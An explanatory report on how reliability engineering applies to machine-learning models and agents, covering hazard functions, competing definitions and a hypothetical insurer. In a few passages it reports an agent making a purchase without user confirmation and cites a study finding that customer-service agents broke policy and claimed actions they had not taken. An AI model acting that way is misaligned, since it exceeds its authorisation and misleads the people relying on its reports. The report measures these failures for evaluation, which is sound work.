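# Reliability engineering for machine-learning models that do not wear out

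## What reliability means in engineering, and what a learned model is

Reliability engineering deals with whether products keep working, for how long and under what conditions. Its mathematics began with nineteenth-century marine and life insurers, who used it to set profitable premiums. Engineers now apply it to pumps, memory chips, aircraft instruments and software.

Machine-learning models are a recent and awkward addition to that list. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, which usually stay fixed while the model is in use. It has no parts that rust or fatigue, but it still fails, and how often depends heavily on what its users ask it to do.

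### The standard definition

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), an international vocabulary standard, defines reliability as an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The wording comes almost unchanged from a 2015 electrotechnical vocabulary. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts this definition for AI and treats validity and reliability together as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST is now revising the framework.

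The definition has five parts: the item, its required performance, failure, the interval and the conditions. In an example from *Reliability*, a short NASA guide by Adams, an aircraft navigation unit has a 0.9991 probability of operating as a named document requires for the next 10 hours in flight. The unit is the item, the document specifies the required performance, and any departure from the document is a failure. The interval is 10 hours and the condition is flight. Adams expresses the "ability" in the definition as a probability, as engineers normally do.

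ISO/IEC allows the interval to be measured in operating cycles or distance instead of clock time, provided that the engineer states the unit. Adams adds demands, which are occasions when someone needs the item to do its job, such as each use of a car's starter. The conditions include the mode of operation, the stress on the item, its surroundings and its maintenance. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of an engineering statistics handbook, lets the reliability engineer and the customer decide what counts as a failure.

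### Survival, hazard and the bathtub curve

Suppose a factory starts a large batch of identical pumps at the same moment. The survival function, R(t), is the probability that a pump lasts beyond time t, or equally the fraction of the batch still running then. The hazard rate, h(t), is the rate of failure at time t among the pumps that have lasted that long. If 1,000 pumps are running at the start of a month and 6 of them fail during its 720 hours, the hazard rate for the month is roughly 6 / (1,000 × 720), or about 8 failures per million pump-hours. Either function determines the other:

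R(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard rate summed (integrated) from 0 to t.

The mean time to failure is the average life of a pump, and it equals the area under R(t). It can mislead on its own. Adams compares two products that both last 100 hours on average. The first has exponentially distributed lifetimes, and the second has normally distributed lifetimes with a standard deviation of 40 hours. On a 10-hour mission, the first has a reliability of 0.905 and the second 0.988, so the first fails about eight times as often.

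For many mechanical and electronic products, a plot of hazard rate against age is shaped like a bathtub. The rate starts high and drops over the first weeks or months, as units with manufacturing defects fail. It then stays roughly level for most of the product's life and climbs at the end as materials wear out.

The exponential distribution describes the level stretch. Its survival function is R(t) = exp(−λt), its hazard rate is the constant λ, and its mean time to failure is 1/λ. Because the hazard rate is constant, a unit that has run for 1,000 hours is as likely to survive the next hour as a new one, and only about 37% of units outlast the mean.

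To cover the rest of the curve, engineers often use the Weibull distribution, which has a scale s, in units of time, and a shape k:

R(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k) and h(t) = (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1).

When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls with age, as in the early period. When k equals 1, the rate is constant and the distribution reduces to the exponential. When k is above 1, the rate rises with age, which indicates wear-out.

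In a NIST example, the lifetimes of car fuel pumps follow a Weibull distribution with shape 1.5 and scale 8,000 hours of use. A typical car runs its pump for 800 hours a year, or 4,000 hours in five years. The probability that a pump survives that long is exp(−0.5^1.5), or 0.70, so about 30% fail within five years. The hazard rate more than doubles from the end of the first year to the end of the fifth.

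An owner who knows this can replace the pump before it fails. A planned replacement is cheaper than a breakdown but throws away some of the pump's remaining life. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen, in *On optimality criteria for age replacement*, calculate the replacement age that minimises the long-run cost per hour. For a shape of 1.5, and a breakdown ten times as expensive as a planned replacement, the best age is 0.378 of the scale. If that cost ratio applied to the fuel pump, the best age would be about 3,025 hours, or 3.8 years. Around a fifth of the pumps would still fail before then, but the policy would cost about 25% less per hour than replacing pumps only when they break.

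Early replacement saves money only because the hazard rate rises with age. If the rate were constant, an old pump would be no more likely to fail than a new one, and replacing it early would waste money however much a breakdown cost.

### Failures that come from the design

Wear is only one source of failure. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. A random hardware failure, such as that of a worn bearing, happens at an unpredictable time and results from degradation in the hardware. A systematic failure, such as one caused by a mistake in a specification, is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", according to Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), which takes its definition from the standard. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation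 or something similar can eliminate it. Some cases fit neither definition well. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Morgan (2018) called the definition of random hardware failure incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that change a bit in a computer's memory.

Software failures are systematic. Littlewood's *Evaluation of Software Dependability* describes software as "pure design", so its unreliability always comes from design faults. The software-quality site arc42 quotes a definition of reliability with the note that "wear does not occur in software" and that the limits on reliability come from faults in requirements, design and implementation, or from changes in context. Reinstalling a program, the closest equivalent to replacing a pump, restores every flaw the old copy had.

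The lack of wear also rules out a standard way to shorten testing, in which hardware engineers run parts hot to make them fail sooner. According to NIST, raising the temperature from 25°C to 125°C speeds up failure by a factor of 133 for one common type of chemical degradation. The method works by accelerating a physical process, and a design flaw involves no such process.

Yet software failures look random to the people who use the software. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains that these failures are called "systematic" because an input that triggers a fault once will trigger it every time in exactly the same circumstances. But nobody can predict when such an input will next arrive, so engineers need probabilities for software just as they do for pumps.

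A hypothetical program reads invoices and mishandles every credit note, which is an invoice with a negative total. At one company, 1 invoice in 200 is a credit note, and they arrive in random order. The program therefore fails with probability 0.005 on each invoice, and its chance of processing 100 invoices without a failure is 0.995^100, or about 61%. At a second company running the same code, credit notes are a hundred times rarer, and the chance is 99.5%.

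The two companies have different operational profiles. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines a profile as the inputs a program receives and their relative frequencies. It measures exposure in execution time, because software can fail only when it runs. If neither the program nor the profile changes, the expected number of failures is λτ, where τ is the execution time and λ is a constant. This constant rate corresponds to the level part of the bathtub curve, without the early period or the wear-out. Strictly, "hazard rate" applies to an item's first failure, but a program usually goes on to the next invoice after getting one wrong. For equipment that returns to service after failing, engineers instead count failures per unit of exposure. When the rate is constant, the two figures are the same.

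Faults in the same product can differ enormously in how often they appear. Littlewood reproduces figures from a large database of problem reports on IBM systems, in which each fault in the most active class would appear about once in 19 months of running. About a third of all the faults were in a class where each would appear about once in 5,000 years. A short trial will find faults of the first class and almost none of the second. Littlewood also concludes that reliability is a property of a program in a particular environment, and that the statistical models of the time could not use a figure measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

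### What a learned model is

A learned model is software too, but nobody writes out its behaviour line by line. Developers choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program then changes the weights in small steps until the formula's outputs match a large set of examples closely enough. For a model that recognises road signs, the examples are photographs with the correct labels. For a large language model, the kind used in chatbots, they are mostly passages of text, and the task is to predict the next fragment. Once training ends, developers normally freeze the weights, so using the model does not change them.

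Unlike the invoice program, a learned model has no complete written specification. An accountant can state the rule for credit notes, and a tester can check the program against it, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a model on examples instead. The examples replace the rule, but they cover only a small part of what the model will later receive. The phrase "as required" in the classical definition of reliability is therefore much vaguer for a learned model than for a pump, and researchers disagree about whether that definition suits learned models at all.

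A learned model is also harder to repair than a conventional program. A programmer can correct the line that mishandles credit notes and leave the rest alone, but a learned model's behaviour is spread over its weights, so a change that fixes one error can affect other answers. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests that some errors inside these algorithms may be impossible to remove.

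A language model's answers can also vary between runs. The model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the program around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a right answer once and a wrong one later, even if nothing has changed. In Littlewood's account of software, the randomness comes from the arrival of demands. With a language model, some of it also comes from the response, so even a single fixed demand may have a failure probability between 0 and 1, rather than exactly 0 or 1.

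The last difference is that a learned model depends on data. Hong and colleagues count the training data as part of the operating environment, alongside physical conditions such as temperature and humidity. An object that never appeared in the training data lies outside the conditions the model was built for, even on a clear day with a perfect camera. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use, and Hong and colleagues trace many prediction errors to it. Such errors can be serious. Of the 126 cases then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports, they judged that 72 involved reliability, and 29 of those involved deaths or injuries. Newspapers favour serious cases, so these figures are weak evidence of how often AI systems cause harm.

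### What can still change over time

Manufacturers use "quality" to mean the share of units that meet their requirements at the start of use. NIST calls this a snapshot and compares reliability to a motion picture of the days that follow. A learned model's accuracy on a fixed test set is also a snapshot. If the weights are frozen, any later change in accuracy must come from something other than the weights.

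A model's failure rate depends largely on conditions outside the model. If the first company in the invoice example began to accept more returns, credit notes would become more common and the failure rate would rise, even though the program had not changed. The right answer can also change for the same input, as when a government changes a tax rate that a model learned from older documents. Hong and colleagues note that models can perform worse over time after deployment because conditions change. This resembles wear-out from the outside, but replacing the model with a fresh copy would not help.

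The configuration can also change. It consists of the exact model version, the prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), the tools and data sources the model can use, and the settings. If a supplier substitutes a newer version or a developer rewords the prompt, the earlier record may no longer apply. For safety-critical software, Littlewood considers it conservative to treat a program as new after any fix and to count only the failure-free running since then.

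A learned model runs on ordinary hardware, which does age. Hong and colleagues say that the rate of soft errors, temporary faults that can flip a bit in a chip, can increase over time.

A model's hazard rate can also rise or fall during a single long task, even though its weights stay the same. When a language model works through a job in many steps, such as repairing a large program, the text and files from earlier steps become part of the input to later ones, so the chance of failure at each step depends on what has accumulated. A wrong figure written down at step 5 may still be there at step 50. The hazard rate can return to its starting level when the next task begins.

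## Deciding whether to keep, adapt or replace the classical definition

Anyone making a reliability claim about a learned model must first decide what "reliability" means. Some researchers consider the classical definition unusable for current systems, and official bodies have published several other definitions. Much of the criticism concerns agents, systems that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as web browsers and databases. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that the classical definition assumes a well-defined failure, a known distribution of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions, and that agents built on language models have none of these. A separate objection is that nothing in a learned model wears out.

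### Time does nothing to fixed weights

The "given time interval" in the classical definition of reliability seems to have no purpose for a machine-learning model. A pump's chance of still working falls with each hour of use, but a file of weights that sits on a disk for ten years will produce the same output probabilities as on the first day, if the disk survives.

Musa and Littlewood dealt with the same problem in ordinary software, where the arrival of demands supplies the randomness. A failure probability needs random demands, not wear. Let Q(x) be the share of demand x in the operational profile, and f(x) the probability that the system fails when it receives x. The probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand is

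p = Σ Q(x) f(x), summed over all possible demands.

For the invoice program in the previous section, f(x) is 1 for credit notes and 0 for everything else, so p is simply the share of credit notes. For a language model, f(x) can take any value from 0 to 1. If demands are independent and neither the profile nor the system changes, the chance of handling n demands without a failure is

R(n) = (1 − p)^n.

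If the demands arrive at random moments, at an average of r per hour, the survival function in clock time is R(t) = exp(−rpt). This is the same exponential distribution that describes the flat part of the bathtub curve, but here it doesn't come from a physical process.

The independence condition matters because failures can cluster. Suppose that credit notes still make up 1 invoice in 200 but always arrive in batches of ten. The failure probability per invoice stays at 0.005, but the chance that 100 consecutive invoices include no credit note rises from 61% to about 95%. Fewer runs contain failures, but the runs that do contain more of them on average.

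The classical definition does not require time to be measured in clock hours. Hong and colleagues suggest counting calls for an algorithm, use cycles for a whole system and miles for a self-driving car. The objection about time therefore fails, but it has some merit when demands are independent and nothing drifts, because a single number, p, then determines the whole survival curve and R(t) adds little.

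### A right answer by an unacceptable route

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may reach a correct outcome through unsafe steps, or produce a result that looks acceptable but breaks an unwritten constraint. In one incident they list, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A tester who checked only whether the order went through would record a success.

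It is also unclear what counts as a failure when a model reasons. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid. It counts it as a success when a system detects a gap in its reasoning and declines to answer or passes the case to a person.

These choices can change the measured failure rate severalfold. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks. It completes 950 correctly but breaks a rule in 40 of those, hands 20 to a person, and gets the other 30 wrong. A tester who ignores the broken rules and accepts the handovers finds a failure rate of 3%. The approach of Pan and colleagues, which counts the broken rules as failures but not the handovers, gives 7%. Counting the handovers as well gives 9%. Selecting the test demands at random does not help a tester choose among these rates.

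The classical definition can accommodate any of the three, because "as required" can cover how a system reaches a result as well as the result itself. Manufacturers of ordinary products also have to agree with customers on what counts as a failure, but an agent's requirements are longer and partly unwritten, and it can be hard to check how the agent reached its result. Pan and colleagues warn that a model's fluent explanation may have been constructed after the fact, so a tester who reads it may misjudge how the model reached its answer. Records of what the agent did, such as the files it changed and the messages it sent, are stronger evidence. The objection still holds in one respect, because somebody has to write the requirement before testing begins and no formula can supply it.

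### Demands that nobody listed

An agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore conclude that there is no fixed distribution of demands, Q(x) in the formula above, over which to average a failure rate.

However, a tester can estimate p from a random sample of demands without listing them all. A company that has run an agent for three months can draw tasks at random from its records, even if it could not describe every kind of task they contain. Ordinary software raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since nobody lists every invoice a billing program could receive.

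The objection is therefore weak for an established service with steady users. It is much stronger for a new product with no records, and for a general-purpose model that thousands of businesses use in different ways. Such a model has many operational profiles, so a single reliability figure for it means very little. Littlewood's conclusion that reliability is a property of a program in a particular environment applies even more strongly to this kind of model.

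Agents add a complication because they partly choose their inputs. The page an agent opens at step 3 depends on what it searched for at step 2, so a new version of the model may open different pages. The problem shrinks if the tester treats a whole task as one demand, since users decide which tasks to submit. Even then, users may give harder tasks to an agent they have come to trust.

### Conditions that drift

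Rabanser and colleagues describe the operating conditions of agents as unspecified because agents respond with some randomness and because the software, data and user behaviour around them drift. The randomness is compatible with the definition, since f(x) already allows for it. Drift is a more serious problem because it can change Q(x), f(x) or both, so a correct reliability figure may be wrong a few months later.

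*Tutorial*, a summary of a conference session on safe and reliable machine learning (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019), describes a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. It performed well on data from the hospital where its developers had trained it and significantly worse at two other hospital networks. A model can also change the conditions it operates in. In predictive policing, another example from *Tutorial*, patrols go where a model forecasts crime and record more crime there, which affects the data for the next model.

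Classical reliability figures, like those for machine-learning models, hold only under stated conditions. A pump's reliability rating for clean water does not apply to seawater. But a pump's owner can usually tell when conditions have changed, while a hospital using a model to read X-rays may have no instrument to detect that its images differ from the training images in a way that matters.

The classical definition can still apply when conditions drift if the evidence of reliability is allowed to expire. Pan and colleagues treat evidence as valid only while the conditions remain materially unchanged, and they require developers to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes. The system's owner can log those changes, but changes in the outside world are harder to notice and need monitoring.

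The argument from software reliability fully resolves the objection about wear, and it resolves the objection about open-ended demands where good records of use exist. It does not settle what counts as a failure or stop conditions from drifting. Rabanser and colleagues do not ask engineers to abandon the classical approach on these grounds. They note that modern safety standards apply its concepts more rigorously, and they want agents to eventually have formal definitions of failure, exposure and conditions.

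### Keeping R(t) and changing what it refers to

Hong and colleagues keep the classical definition and build a framework called SMART around it. The engineer maps the system's structure (S), chooses metrics (M), analyses why the system fails (A), assesses its reliability (R) and plans tests (T). In their main example, self-driving cars, a failure is a disengagement, in which the software or the backup driver decides that the driver must take over. Exposure is the distance driven.

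Their model of failure separates events in the world from the system's ability to cope with them. Disturbances such as unfamiliar objects, noisy data and deliberate attacks arrive at certain rates. If disturbances of type j arrive at rate λ_j, and each causes a failure with probability p_j, the overall failure rate is

λ = Σ λ_j p_j.

A hypothetical delivery robot meets a blocked pavement 20 times per 1,000 miles and fails on 1% of those occasions. Snow covers its camera twice per 1,000 miles, and it fails on 25% of those. Its failure rate is therefore 0.7 per 1,000 miles (0.2 + 0.5). In a city where snow covered the camera three times as often, the rate would be 1.7. A better model would lower the two failure probabilities, while moving to another city changes how often the robot meets each condition.

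This could let engineers use evidence from one environment in another, which Littlewood thought the statistical models of his time could not do. But it works only if the engineer has identified the important types of disturbance, since the sum leaves out any others, and if the failure probabilities stay the same in the new place. Those probabilities could change if, for example, snow in the second city is heavier as well as more frequent.

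Hong and colleagues also point out that traditional models of reliability growth, which is the fall in failure rate as people find and repair faults, assume that reliability approaches 1 as testing continues. Learned models may violate this assumption because some of their errors may be permanent. Hong and colleagues cite a 1990 proposal by Bastani and Chen that adds two streams of failures, one with a falling rate and one with a fixed rate, so the total failure rate levels off above zero however long testing lasts.

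Pan and colleagues, who include one of the SMART researchers, extend the approach to agents. They keep R(t) but broaden the "intended function" to include reasoning, document retrieval, tool calls and coordination between agents. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current and a technician accepts it, which leads to a wrong action. No single component seems to have failed by itself, so a claim about the language model alone would not cover this failure.

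Three classical reliability terms can take on new meanings for machine-learning models. Exposure can mean miles, task-hours or tool calls. Stress can mean reworded queries, unbalanced training data or planted traps, and repair can mean retraining the model or placing tighter limits on its actions.

The classical concept of exposure applies easily to machine-learning models, but those of stress and repair do not. Heat tests rely on a known link between temperature and the speed of a chemical reaction, but engineers have no comparable law for converting a failure rate on hostile prompts into one on ordinary prompts. Pan and colleagues therefore limit the purpose of stress tests on models to showing how performance degrades and whether people can detect, contain and recover from failures.

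Retraining a model to repair a fault calls for caution because it can disturb answers unrelated to the fault. Pan and colleagues apply the same caution to systems that modify themselves in use, counting each retained update as a repair that requires fresh testing. If a system handles 500 tasks a day and updates itself every night, no version handles more than 500 tasks in the field. R(t) is well defined for such a system but may be impossible to estimate usefully.

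### Using a failure probability per demand

The quantity p can also serve as the reliability measure by itself. It suits an image classifier or a question-answering system, where each use is short and separate. Testers estimate it by running a random sample of demands and counting the failures.

p resembles the error rate on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. The two can differ widely because p depends on the mix of questions that users send, while a benchmark's designers choose its mix. The invoice program gets 99.5% of invoices right at the first company in the example, but it would score 50% on a benchmark made up half of credit notes.

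Pan and colleagues call average task success the least informative form of evidence, because it hides the route, the exposure, the dependence between failures and their severity. A misspelt name and a deleted database each count as one failure. An engineer can account for severity by stating separate probabilities, such as one for any failure and another for failures that destroy data. Dependence between failures is harder to recover, as the example of batched credit notes shows, and so is any change in risk during a long task.

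### Describing behaviour with several scores

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed safety practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result. Robustness is whether performance holds up when the wording, tools or surroundings change. Predictability is whether the system can identify when it is likely to fail, and safety is how much harm its failures do. They measure these with twelve metrics and call this a "working operationalization", not a redefinition of reliability.

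They defend this partly by analogy with software reliability engineering, which they argue began with defect counts and failure-rate estimates and developed formal models later. Researchers can likewise start measuring agents before they agree on the theory.

The main advantage is that testers can compare agents now, without an operational profile. Separate scores also help when an agent reaches the right result by an unacceptable route. Rabanser and colleagues use τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent succeeds if the final database state is correct, and they score rule violations separately. The 40 rule-breaking successes in the hypothetical trial would therefore still count as successes but would lower the safety score.

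A user cannot use the profile to estimate how likely the next task is to fail. Its metrics are meant to be independent of capability, so an agent that always fails at the same task is perfectly consistent on it. The choice of test tasks also brings back part of the problem of open-ended demands, because robustness to reworded airline booking requests is weak evidence of robustness in legal research.

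Rabanser and colleagues also deliberately leave out hostile attacks, which matter for any agent that reads the open web. They leave out availability, meaning whether the service is running, because it depends on the supplier's infrastructure. If a hospital cannot reach its model for an afternoon, that is a failure under the classical definition, but it would not change the four scores.

### Two earlier frameworks

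Some of these ideas appeared before agents were common. In 2019, Saria and Subbaswamy drew three principles from reliability engineering: preventing failures, identifying failures and monitoring reliability during use, and maintaining the system by fixing failures. They wrote about models that predict a category or a number.

On prevention, they traced failures to poor data, changes in environment, modelling errors and poor reporting of what a model was for. On monitoring, they described checking an individual prediction by testing whether the new case is close to the training examples and whether the model was accurate on the nearest ones. A system can reject predictions that fail these checks. They called maintenance "a largely open area", with no settled way to tell when a model needed an update or to make one safely.

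This plan of work did not include a measure of reliability. Pan and colleagues' 2026 programme covers the same three activities and adds much of the detail missing from the third, with formal failure reports, corrective actions and comparisons of failure rates before and after each repair.

Plex, a 2022 Google project on large image and text models, instead treated reliability as a combination of good uncertainty estimates, robust generalization to unfamiliar data, and adaptation (the ability to learn a new task from a few examples). This definition described a good foundation for many applications more than the dependability of any one of them. The emphasis changed when models began to take actions. The four concerns of Rabanser and colleagues include versions of uncertainty and generalization, but have consistency and safety in place of adaptation.

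### Official definitions that disagree

Standards do not settle the question. NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk*, a discussion draft from October 2021, called a model reliable if small changes in its input do not affect its output and if it is free from measurement bias. The idea came from the social sciences, where a reliable questionnaire gives stable results. Rabanser and colleagues would class much of this as robustness, but the draft used "robustness" to mean whether a model works in settings beyond those of its training.

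By 2023 NIST had adopted the classical definition, with a note that the period may include "the entire lifetime of the system". This definition and the one in the earlier draft can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A pedestrian detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every image meets the draft's first condition, insensitivity to small changes, but does not perform as required. Some small changes should also alter the output, such as adding "not" to an instruction to delete a file.

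Even the 2023 wording can be interpreted in more than one way. In a 2022 paper for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco compared a draft containing that wording with the US Defense Department's use of "reliable", which covered safety, security and effectiveness within defined uses. Probasco preferred NIST's narrower term and took it to mean that an error rate does not worsen over time. Probasco's example is software that recognises missile carriers, which must stay at 99.99% accuracy and not slip to 98%.

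Requiring a classifier to maintain a given accuracy is useful, but it is different from requiring it to perform "without failure" for an interval. If errors are independent, a classifier whose accuracy stays at 99.99% has a 37% chance of classifying 10,000 images without a mistake.

ISO/IEC 22989, an international vocabulary of AI terms from 2022, defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results, without mentioning an interval or a probability. Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues give a stricter definition in an undated reference entry titled *Reliability*, in which an AI system behaves exactly as its designers "intended and anticipated". Few learned models could meet that definition, since developers use them partly because nobody can anticipate every correct output. They note that some methods from software reliability do not transfer directly to AI because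 there is no clear specification.

IEC 61508, the safety standard that separates random hardware failures from systematic ones, handles software differently again. It sorts safety functions into levels by how much they must reduce risk. Rabanser and colleagues explain that it links these levels both to target probabilities of dangerous failure and to "systematic capability", which concerns protection against design faults. Software falls under systematic capability, so its developers normally have to show that they used sufficiently rigorous methods rather than calculate a failure rate for the program. Littlewood, by contrast, assigns probabilities to software failures. The standard's approach leaves a gap for learned models, because careful coding of the training program is weak evidence of how the resulting weights will behave.

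As of early December 2026, the classical definition remains NIST's current one, though its wording may change again in the current revision. A notice on the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) mentions a July 2025 White House instruction to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change, none of which affects the definition of reliability. NIST's main AI page, now called *Super intelligence* and last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its original name.

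### Choosing a notion

The classical definition is still the best starting point for a particular configuration in a known use, with demands, miles or task-hours replacing clock time where appropriate. Anyone who uses it must state what counts as a failure and specify the amount of use and the conditions that the claim covers. If these are unknown, as they often are when a buyer compares general-purpose agents, a set of behavioural scores is less misleading than a failure probability based on an invented operational profile. The scores can also accompany a failure probability, since the two measure different things.

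The other notions have narrower uses. For example, a steady error rate is a sensible requirement for a long-running service, but only if the rate is also specified.

| Notion | What it measures | What it requires | What it leaves out | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival function over time or exposure | Chance of no failure over a stated amount of use | A definition of failure, a unit of exposure and stable or modelled conditions | Severity, unless the engineer models it separately | Long tasks, vehicles and continuous services |
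| Failure probability per demand | Chance that one use fails | A yes-or-no test of failure and a representative sample of demands | Order and clustering of failures; severity, unless stated separately | Short, separate uses such as classifying an image |
| Profile of behavioural scores | Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety | Repeated runs, altered tasks and confidence scores | Chance that the next task fails; availability; hostile attacks | Comparing agents before their use is known |
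| Prevention, identification and maintenance | Nothing directly; it organises the work | People responsible for each activity | A reliability figure | Planning a reliability programme |
| Uncertainty, generalization and adaptation | Quality of a model as a base for many tasks | A broad collection of test datasets | Actions, their consequences and the particular use | Selecting a base model to develop further |
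| Insensitivity to small input changes | Stability of the output | Pairs of inputs that should receive the same answer | Whether the stable answer is correct | One test among several |
| Steady error rate | Change in performance during service | Repeated measurements on comparable demands | Whether the starting rate was acceptable | Monitoring a system already in use |
| Rigour of development | Protection against design faults | Records of the methods that developers used | Observed behaviour of the trained weights | Conventional software around the model |

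## Specifying the system, the failure, the conditions and the unit of use

The rest of this report uses the example of a hypothetical insurer that uses a model to decide whether to pay claims, of which it receives 2,000 a day. A failure is a payment that the customer's policy excludes, and the insurer will accept at most 1 failure in 10,000 claims. At that rate, the model would make a wrong payment every 5 days on average.

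Nobody could check the target as it stands. A tester would need to know whether a misread document counts against the model, whether the figure covers the week after a storm, and how to treat insurance claims that the model passes to a clerk. According to Pan and colleagues, a reliability claim is valid only if it has a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the conditions under which the claim holds) and documented evidence. The evidence has to match the definition and the envelope, so an audit of 10,000 car claims would not support a figure for home claims.

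An engineer also has to define the boundary of the system and the unit of use, because these determine what the reliability figure measures. The insurer might write down the following choices before testing begins.

| Element | Choice in the insurance example |
|---|---|
| System | The model with its prompt and settings, the policy database and the software that reads claim documents |
| Required function | Pay valid claims, refuse excluded ones and refer doubtful ones to a clerk |
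| Failure | A payment that the policy excludes |
| Recorded separately | Wrong refusals, referrals, skipped checks, outages and the size of each wrong payment |
| Conditions | Home and car claims in one country under the current policy wording, including storms and ordinary attempts at fraud |
| Unit of use | One claim received |
| Target | At most 1 failure in 10,000 claims |
| Evidence | Audits of randomly chosen claims, valid for this configuration |

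### Where the system ends

Suppose the document reader misreads a policy number, so the model correctly applies the wrong customer's policy and the insurer pays an excluded claim. A failure rate for the model alone would not count this payment.

Musa and Williams (2014) point out in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* that customers do not care which part of a system caused a failure. Their example is a call-forwarding service that is allowed to fail on 200 calls per million. The telephone network accounts for 95 of those failures, the operating system for 4 and the hardware for 1, which leaves 100 for the new software. If the developers had allowed their own software all 200 failures, the service could have failed on 300 calls per million.

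An agent can fail in more places than a model can. Pan and colleagues sort agent failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent chooses and checks its steps, the agent's conduct (such as acting without authorization), and the network of agents and people around it. A claim about the model alone covers only part of the first level, which also includes data pipelines, document retrieval and the computers that run the model.

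A reliability figure for the model alone still helps a buyer compare suppliers, if the supplier labels it as such. The specification must also state whether the system includes the people who check the model's output. If a clerk reviews every large payment before it leaves the bank, the insurer must state whether the failure rate counts errors before or after the review.

### Which errors count, and how much

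A model that refused every claim would meet the insurer's target. The insurer therefore needs a separate limit on wrong refusals, which harm customers instead of the company. A combined count of the two kinds of error would hide a change that made one rarer and the other more common.

Failures of the same kind can also differ in severity. Teaching slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology reproduce a table by Musa that sets an acceptable failure rate for each level of harm. A failure that costs $10 is acceptable once in 10 hours of operation, and one that costs $1,000 is acceptable once in 1,000 hours. A failure that kills one or two people, at a cost of around $1 million, is acceptable once in a million hours. In each case the cost multiplied by the rate is $1 per hour, so the table holds the expected loss constant. That policy suits an organisation that can absorb any single loss,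 but few could absorb the table's worst case, which involves hundreds of deaths and a cost above $1 billion.

Pan and colleagues use a similar product, in which risk is roughly the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They warn that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, which makes the average severity hard to estimate. Suppose that 99 of every 100 wrong insurance payments are for $500 and the other is for $200,000. The average is about $2,500, and the large payment accounts for 80% of the loss. If an auditor found ten wrong payments, there would be a 90% chance that all ten were for $500. With a separate limit on large wrong payments, the insurer would have to look for them deliberately.

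### When the model declines to decide

An insurer that counts justified referrals as successes, as Pan and colleagues would, must still watch for needless ones. A model that refers a simple, valid claim delays the customer and uses a clerk's time. An auditor can find such cases by checking a sample of the referrals.

Referrals also affect the denominator of the failure rate. If the model refers 400 of its 2,000 daily claims and makes one wrong payment every five days, it fails on 1 in 10,000 claims received but 1 in 8,000 claims decided. The insurer in the example counts claims received, because that is what customers send. This choice favours a model that refers more claims, since one that referred every claim would never fail. The insurer therefore has to report the share of claims referred alongside the failure rate.

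Declining counts as a success only if somebody can take over in time. A clerk can review a claim the next morning, but a self-driving car that disengages in a motorway lane may create a new danger.

### A correct result by an unacceptable process

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much difference it makes to count bad procedure as failure. They ran three language models as customer-service agents on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, four times per task. GPT-5 then read the transcripts and looked for six kinds of violation:

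- taking an action that company policy forbids
- misstating the policy to the customer
- claiming to have done something that the agent had not done
- misreporting data, such as a price
- ignoring the customer's stated wishes
- leaving a direct question unanswered

Between 27% and 78% of the successes on the benchmark contained at least one violation, depending on the model and task type. The retail results show how much the stricter definition can change a comparison.

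| Model | Retail success rate, final result only | Retail success rate, with no violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Mistral-Large-3 does better than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the first measure but worse on the second. All three models are now well behind the strongest ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. A buyer comparing newer models would still face the same choice of definition.

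Cao and colleagues checked by hand all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had marked as containing violations and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. Some of the rest involved only minor wording differences, such as "forfeited" in place of "non-refundable". The check covered only the marked cases, so it does not show how many violations GPT-5 missed. The method also treats every violation as equally serious, so an unanswered question disqualifies a success just as a forbidden refund does.

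A comparable case for the insurer would be a model that pays a valid claim without opening the medical report that its instructions require. The payment is correct and is not a failure under the insurer's definition. Recording skipped checks separately is still useful, because a model that skips the report on a valid claim may also skip it on an excluded one.

### Hazards without a malfunction

A system can also do harm when every part works as its makers intended. *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), now under review, covers such hazards in cars. Its companion, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a bug in the braking software.

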